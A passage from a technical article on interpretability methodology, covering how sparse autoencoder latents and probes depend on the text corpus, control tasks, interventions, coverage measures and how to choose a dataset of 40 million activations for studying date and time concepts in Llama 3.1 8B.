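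Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find only what is in the text. They cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess ideas, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't correspond to any rare token in the record of a game. In language, many concepts have their own words, which makes it easier for a random network to appear to represent them.

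### What persists when the text changes

Some results do hold up on new text. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues looked for "expert neurons", whose activations separate sentences about a concept such as "cat" from sentences about other concepts. They had language models write the sentences, half in the style of stories and half as factual descriptions.

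A pilot study on GPT-2 repeated the search with eight random samples of sentences. It compared two sets of expert neurons by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was about 0.8, which means that two sets of 100 neurons would share about 89. It made little difference which language model wrote the sentences, and using more than 300 sentences per concept added little.

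*ExpertLens*, the 2026 version of this work, describes the results as stable across models and datasets. In the pilot, however, all the sentences came from the same kinds of prompt. Switching between such sentences is a much smaller change than going from Quora questions to novels, so the stability doesn't contradict the BERT result.

Fedzechkina and colleagues have stronger evidence that the neurons reflect what the model learned. In Pythia-12B, the overlap between two concepts' expert neurons had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of how similar the concepts are, close to the 0.84 agreement between people. After a single training step, when the weights were still nearly random, the correlation was not significant. Both measurements used the same sentences, so the text alone can't explain the correlation.

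SAE latents are less stable. An informal experiment from February 2025, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, trained SAEs with 12,288 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, using different corpora. It matched latents by decoder direction alone:

| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed (OpenWebText) | 55% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
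| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

TinyStories is a collection of simple synthetic stories, while the other datasets contain mostly web text or a broad mixture of sources. Changing the dataset replaced more latents than changing the seed, even when both datasets were broad.

Two SAEs trained on different corpora could match on few latents even if every latent in both were a real feature of GPT-2, because a dictionary of this size has room mainly for the most frequent features, and children's stories and web pages have different ones. A low match rate therefore doesn't show that most latents belong to the dataset. A match doesn't prove that a latent belongs to the model either. All of these corpora contain words like "river", so two SAEs trained on the same random network might both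 have a latent for it. Matching shows which latents depend on the choice of corpus, but separating features from artefacts requires other checks.

### Control tasks

A labelled dataset can also lead a researcher to credit the model with something the probe learned for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. A flexible probe could do this by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. To measure this ability, they gave every distinct word a random label, the same wherever it occurred, and trained a second probe on those labels. They define

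selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They used activations from ELMo, an older language model, and from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input:

| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
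| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer is barely more accurate than the linear one, but it can memorise nearly all the random labels, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. The untrained network comes within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer on the real task, but its lower selectivity suggests that its probe relied more on recognising words. Because even the untrained network's selectivity, 20.6, is well above zero, researchers should compare a model's selectivity with that of an untrained network instead of accepting any positive value.

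More training data can make this problem worse. When Hewitt and Liang cut the number of training sentences, selectivity on this task rose with little loss of accuracy, presumably because memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes more examples than learning a general rule.

The random labels need to depend on the shortcut the researcher suspects the probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position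 but removed any other pattern. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

The same method could test the volcano probe from the previous section. If the suspected shortcut is the country, the researcher would shuffle the volcano labels among articles about the same country. A probe that only detects the country would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

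Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74% accuracy on random word labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. The paper's other tests had suggested that this method was the most selective of those compared. The paper questions the assumption that success with random labels comes only from the probe, because the activations may already contain the information needed to predict them, such as each word's identity. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, not as evidence that the property is absent.

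### Naming on one corpus, testing on another

A second corpus can reveal that a neuron or latent has the wrong name, which control tasks for probes can't do. A description of neuron 221 based on Quora questions would probably pass a test on other Quora questions, but it would fail on Wikipedia, where the highest-scoring sentences begin with dates. For this reason, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets.

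A real feature can fail this test if its name is too narrow or if the second corpus contains too few examples of the concept. A latent for the word "river" in a random network should pass on any corpus that mentions rivers, so passing doesn't show that the model learned the feature. The test is therefore most useful for checking names, and judging what training contributed still requires a random network for comparison.

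Researchers can also describe features without top examples. *Circuit Insights* (2025) does this using the model's weights. Its descriptions averaged 0.63 for clarity over the ten layers it reports, compared with 0.50 for a method based on top examples and 0.46 for descriptions from the public database Neuronpedia. This method doesn't need a corpus to name features, but an SAE's dictionary still depends on the corpus used to train it.

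### Changing the model's output

An intervention tests whether the model uses a direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied how a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. The researchers varied the strength of one neuron that seemed to help produce the capital's name. In most examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A random network would fail this test because it gives no sensible answers to change.

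The method also works on large models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) cites a study that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affected the model's behaviour.

A direction can affect the output and still have the wrong name. A large enough push along almost any direction will change what a model writes, so the researcher should compare the effect with that of equally large pushes along random directions. The change also has to fit the name and occur on more than one kind of text. The experiment on capitals shows what the neuron does in questions about capitals, but the neuron may do other things in other text.

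Researchers also disagree about whether interventions can mislead even when they have exactly the predicted effect. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that they can if the researcher copies only part of an activation from one run to another. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 in sentences about volcanoes and 0 in others, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output, but it is always 0 in ordinary text. The activation is then (1, 0) for an ordinary sentence about volcanoes and (0, 0) for any other ordinary sentence.

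If the researcher copies only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), the second sentence's activation becomes (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second number is now 0.5. The researcher may conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent volcanoes, although in ordinary text the number that tracks volcanoes has no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that seem intuitive and correct. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Whoever is right, a researcher can check whether an intervention produces activations that ordinary text never produces. In the example, a second number of 0.5 would be a clear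 warning.

### Testing a richer corpus against random weights

Random weights also offer a way to test the original objection. A researcher could train four SAEs of the same width on the same number of tokens, using a narrow and a broad corpus on both a trained model and a random version of it. The researcher would then count the latents in each SAE whose descriptions predict their firing on a third corpus. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

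| Model | Narrow corpus | Broad corpus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 6,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Random weights | 5,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 |

The broad corpus yields 3,000 more features for the trained model and 2,500 more for the random network, which has learned nothing. Only the difference of 500 is good evidence that the broad corpus revealed more of what the model had learned. If the random network had gained only 200, the case for the broad corpus would be much stronger. This subtraction is cautious, because some of the 2,500 may correspond to words that the trained model does represent.

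None of the studies above ran this comparison. Heap and colleagues' main experiments used a single source of text, and the experiment on matching latents across corpora used only a trained model. A useful second test would be to intervene on the latents that appear only with the broad corpus, starting with those that fire on many different words. For example, a latent for volcanic eruptions that fires on "ash", "lava" and "crater" is unlikely to come from a random network. If increasing its activation makes the trained model write about eruptions, the broad corpus has revealed something that the model uses.

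## How to measure coverage and choose a dataset

A researcher can quantify how broad a corpus is by checking its text against a list of concepts, measuring how evenly it covers a set of topics, or counting how many latents of an existing SAE it activates. These measures can rank the same two corpora in opposite orders.

### Counting concepts from a list

The most direct measure starts with a list of concepts that the researcher writes before looking at the corpus. Coverage is then

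(listed concepts that occur at least m times) / (all listed concepts)

A text search gives a first count of how often a concept appears. It doesn't require running the language model, so it can cover billions of tokens with little compute, but it returns false matches and misses real examples. A search for the month "May" also finds the verb, and a search for "deadline" misses "I need it by Friday". Reading a sample of the matches helps correct for the false ones. If 50 of 200 sampled matches for "second" refer to the unit of time, then 10,000 matches in the corpus probably include about 2,500 real ones.

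The bigger weakness is that a list contains only what somebody thought of. Two people who write lists independently can estimate how much they both missed. Suppose one names 150 concepts about dates and times, the other names 120, and 90 are on both lists. The estimated total is 150 × 120 / 90 = 200. The combined list has 180, so about 20 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because people tend to think of the same obvious concepts.

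### The effective number of topics

A rougher measure needs only a topic label for each document. If topic i makes up a share sᵢ of the tokens, the effective number of topics is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

If four topics each make up 25% of the dataset, the effective number of topics is 4. If one topic makes up 70% and the other three make up 10% each, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective number is 2.6.

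The effective number of topics is a quick way to spot a corpus that one subject dominates, but it is a poor guide to coverage of rare concepts. Suppose corpus A has ten topics with 9% of the tokens each and 1,000 topics with 0.01% each, while corpus B has 100 topics with 1% each. The effective number is 22 for A and 100 for B. Yet in 40 million tokens, each rare topic in A has 4,000 tokens, which is enough for many purposes. By that standard, A covers 1,010 topics and B covers 100.

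The measure also ignores size, since 100 tokens on 100 different topics would score as high as corpus B. It depends on the labels too, because splitting "history" into centuries raises the score without changing the text. It is therefore useful only for comparing corpora of similar size with the same labels.

### Counting the latents that a corpus activates

An existing SAE can replace the handwritten list, with each latent as one entry. In *Less is Enough*, Li and colleagues call their version feature activation coverage. They run each text through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and apply an SAE to the layer 16 activations. A dataset covers a latent if the latent's activation exceeds a threshold, normally zero, on at least one token.

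GPT-4o mini then reads the ten passages that activate each latent most strongly and judges whether the latent is relevant to the task. For detecting toxic requests, a latent for questions about robbery counts as relevant, but one for the word "According" does not. The score is

(relevant latents that the dataset activates) / (relevant latents that a large reference corpus activates)

Li and colleagues used this score to improve training data. For the toxicity task, they found 214 relevant latents that their starting data did not activate. They had a language model write examples for these latents and kept 200 of them. Adding the examples raised a toxicity classifier's score from 39 to 63, on a precision–recall scale where 100 is perfect. With randomly chosen latents, the classifier scored 51, so about half of the gain came from targeting the missing ones.

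They also varied coverage and size separately. Scores rose as the new examples covered 30%, 60%, 90% and then all of the missing latents, even when every set had 200 examples. At a given level of coverage, increasing the number of examples to 200 helped only a little. Across four tasks, the correlation between coverage and performance ranged from 0.72 to 0.95. Variety of wording was a much worse predictor. In the toxicity task, the share of distinct words had a correlation of −0.58 with performance.

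These results come from training language models and may not carry over to fitting an SAE. A few examples may be enough to fine-tune a model that already represents the concept, but an SAE needs many activations to learn the concept's direction. An audit for interpretability should therefore count the latents that fire at least m times. *H-MSAE* (2026), which selects instruction data from a fixed pool, compromises by making each further example of a concept add less to the score.

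The percentage also depends heavily on the settings. In the toxicity data, coverage fell from 82% to 46% when Li and colleagues raised the activation threshold from 0 to 1. The width of the reference SAE matters just as much. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) measured the share of latents that 200 short Wikipedia passages activated in two SAEs for GPT-2. The share was 72% with 32,000 latents and 39% with 128,000, although the number of activated latents roughly doubled. They also exclude any latent that fewer than 20 passages activate, because estimates from so few are unreliable.

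### What a reference dictionary leaves out

The most serious problem with latent coverage is that it is circular. Li and colleagues trained their reference SAE, which has 65,536 latents, on about 113 million tokens of instructions and conversations. If a concept never appears in that data, the SAE has no latent for it, and a dataset can score 100% without covering that concept.

Suppose a model represents 10,000 concepts and the reference SAE has latents for 6,000 of them. A dataset covers 5,700 of those 6,000 and 1,000 of the other 4,000. Its measured coverage is 95% (5,700 of 6,000), but its true coverage is 67% (6,700 of 10,000). If the researcher adds text on the 3,000 missing concepts that have no latents, measured coverage may not change.

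Using two reference SAEs trained on different sources reduces the problem, as does using a handwritten list of concepts, which doesn't depend on any SAE. The researcher can also look for text that the reference SAE reconstructs unusually badly. Some of this text will just be garbled, but some may contain concepts the SAE lacks.

Latent coverage is more reliable for comparing two sources than as an absolute score. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on open SAEs for the Qwen models, compares benchmarks by the latents that fire on the last token of each question. It defines

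overlap(A, B) = (latents that both A and B activate) / (latents that A activates)

GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition-level ones. MATH activates 63% of the latents that GSM8K activates, but GSM8K activates only 10% of those that MATH activates. MATH therefore activates about six times as many latents as GSM8K, and adding GSM8K to it would contribute relatively few new ones. A researcher can measure the overlap between a candidate corpus and the current one in both directions, using equal numbers of tokens so that the larger corpus has no advantage.

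*Qwen-Scope* also plots the share of a benchmark's latents that a random subset activates as the subset grows. If the curve levels off early, further examples mostly activate the same latents. Across 17 benchmarks, a redundancy score based on this curve had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how well small subsets preserved the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. A flat curve is a sign to try another source of text, although a narrow reference SAE will also flatten the curve.

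### What the open suites use

Anyone who studies a Gemma or Qwen model can use a public SAE as the reference. Developers trained the recent suites mainly on text like the models' own training data. McDougall and colleagues did this for the Gemma 3 base models, and the Qwen team sampled its in-house pretraining data to train SAEs at every layer of seven models. Neither group has published its corpus, so outside researchers can't count how often a concept occurs in it.

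The amounts of data are also far beyond most budgets. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that the first Gemma Scope, from 2024, used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with about a million. That is about 244,000 tokens per latent for the narrowest SAEs and 15,000 for the widest.

For the newer suite, Google's download page *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents for most work. The larger size is probably better for auditing rare concepts.

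### Choosing 40 million activations

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B represents dates and times, and whether it uses the same features in conversation, code and ordinary prose. The researcher can store 40 million activations, which take up about 305 GiB for this model. That many activations were roughly enough for 32,000 latents in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments on web text, with 16 passes over the data.

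The researcher starts with the combined list of 180 concepts and sets a minimum number of occurrences for each. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a dictionary of this width, if all its latents are alive, has latents for concepts that occur at least about 1,200 times in 40 million tokens. If a concept is present on one in 20 tokens of a relevant passage, 1,200 occurrences require 24,000 tokens. All 180 concepts then require 4.3 million tokens, or 11% of the 40-million-token budget, and fewer if some passages cover several concepts. A list of about 1,700 concepts would use the whole budget.

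Narrowing the dictionary to 16,000 latents raises the minimum to about 2,400, because a concept then has to be twice as common to get its own latent.

The next step is the audit, which the table illustrates for five of the concepts with invented numbers. The first four numeric columns give occurrences per million tokens. The mixture consists of 10 million tokens of encyclopedia text, 10 million of dialogue, 5 million of code and 15 million of web text.

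| Concept | Encyclopedia | Dialogue | Code | Web | Total in 40M of web text | Total in mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 800 | 20 | 1 | 100 | 4,000 | 9,705 |
| Relative days ("next Tuesday") | 5 | 400 | 2 | 150 | 6,000 | 6,310 |
| Timestamps | 1 | 10 | 600 | 20 | 800 | 3,410 |
| Time zones | 30 | 60 | 150 | 40 | 1,600 | 2,250 |
| Islamic months | 60 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 80 | 640 |

Web text alone has too few timestamps and mentions of Islamic months. The mixture has enough timestamps, and the researcher can add enough mentions of the months by swapping in about 11,200 tokens from articles on the Islamic calendar, which is only 44 passages of 256 tokens. The passages should come from as many different articles as possible, so that the latent doesn't depend on one writer's phrasing.

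The sample is poorly suited to the second half of the question because 3,000 of the 3,410 timestamps come from code and only 100 from dialogue. If the SAE learns a latent that fires on timestamps only in code, the researcher won't know whether this reflects the model or the imbalance in the sample. The researcher should either add conversations in which people discuss timestamps or drop the comparison between code and dialogue.

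*Breaking the Block* suggests running each conversation separately, in the model's own chat format. Researchers should also record how common each source is in the model's normal use so they can correct averages later. If code makes up 25% of normal use but 12.5% of the mixture, each code activation should count double in the average reconstruction error.

### Running the pilot

The pilot compares random samples of 10, 20 and 40 million activations from the mixture, with three random seeds for each size. All nine runs can share the stored activations. Each run should have 640 million presentations, like the final run, because a shorter pilot can make too small a sample look sufficient. With 128 million presentations, Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs with 32,000 latents plateaued at 16 million unique activations instead of 40 million.

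The gain from the last doubling gives a rough idea of how much more data would help. On mathematical text, going from 20 to 40 million activations raised explained variance by 0.0085, and going from 40 to 640 million added another 0.0065. On Python code, the gains were 0.0038 and 0.0036. In both cases, the increase from 40 to 640 million added slightly less than the doubling before it. Two examples aren't enough to establish a rule, but a gain of 0.02 from that doubling in the pilot would suggest that 40 million is too few.

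Rare concepts hardly affect explained variance, so the researcher also needs a score for each concept on the list. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable test, which finds the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then fits a probe to that latent alone. The pilot SAEs should have the same number of active latents per token, because many of the benchmark's scores vary strongly with sparsity.

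The final test should use sources outside the mixture, such as emails, meeting transcripts and server logs. The researcher has to audit their coverage too, since five examples of a concept are too few to show whether its latent works. If a latent does well on the mixture but badly on emails, its name may be too broad, or it may have learned a clue specific to the mixture.

Experiments support the decision to include dialogue and, at least for reconstruction, the sample size. The minimum of 1,200 is an extrapolation from one model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The four-way split, the three seeds and the choice of test sources are judgement calls, and nobody has compared this mixture with 40 million activations from the web alone.

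### How the goal changes the choice

The same budget calls for different text when the question changes:

| Goal | Text to collect | Main test | Evidence for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad inventory of features | Many subjects and formats, sampled evenly | Number of listed concepts with a latent that works on other sources | Mostly theory and synthetic data |
| Detector for one concept | Labelled examples from every setting where people will use it, with near misses | AUROC on a kind of text left out of training | Direct experiments with probes |
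| Faithful reconstruction | Random sample of the model's normal input | Next-token prediction on that input | Direct comparison with farthest-point sampling |
| Claim about one named latent | Many varied examples of the concept, plus near misses | Whether the latent reappears with other seeds and keeps its meaning on other text | Direct for seeds, untested for replayed data |

The detector will rarely need 40 million activations, so most of the effort should go into finding varied examples and labelling them correctly.

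For the other goals, the researcher should decide which score matters before running the pilot, since the scores can give different rankings. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, were slightly worse than some others at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. The amount of data needed also depends on the score. In Koriagin and colleagues' runs with 32,000 latents, tests with small probes came close to their best result at 20 million unique activations, while automated interpretability took eight times as many. Neither score changed much over the range, so a budget of 40 million is still reasonable for an inventory.

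Forty million activations are most likely to be too few for a claim about a named latent, because Ghosh and colleagues could match so few latents at that scale. The researcher can sometimes avoid training new SAEs, because *Gemma Scope 2* includes SAEs trained with extra random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at selected layers. If a latent for time zones appears in only one of those SAEs, the researcher shouldn't present it as a basic unit of the model, but can still report that the model distinguishes time zones if a probe confirms it.
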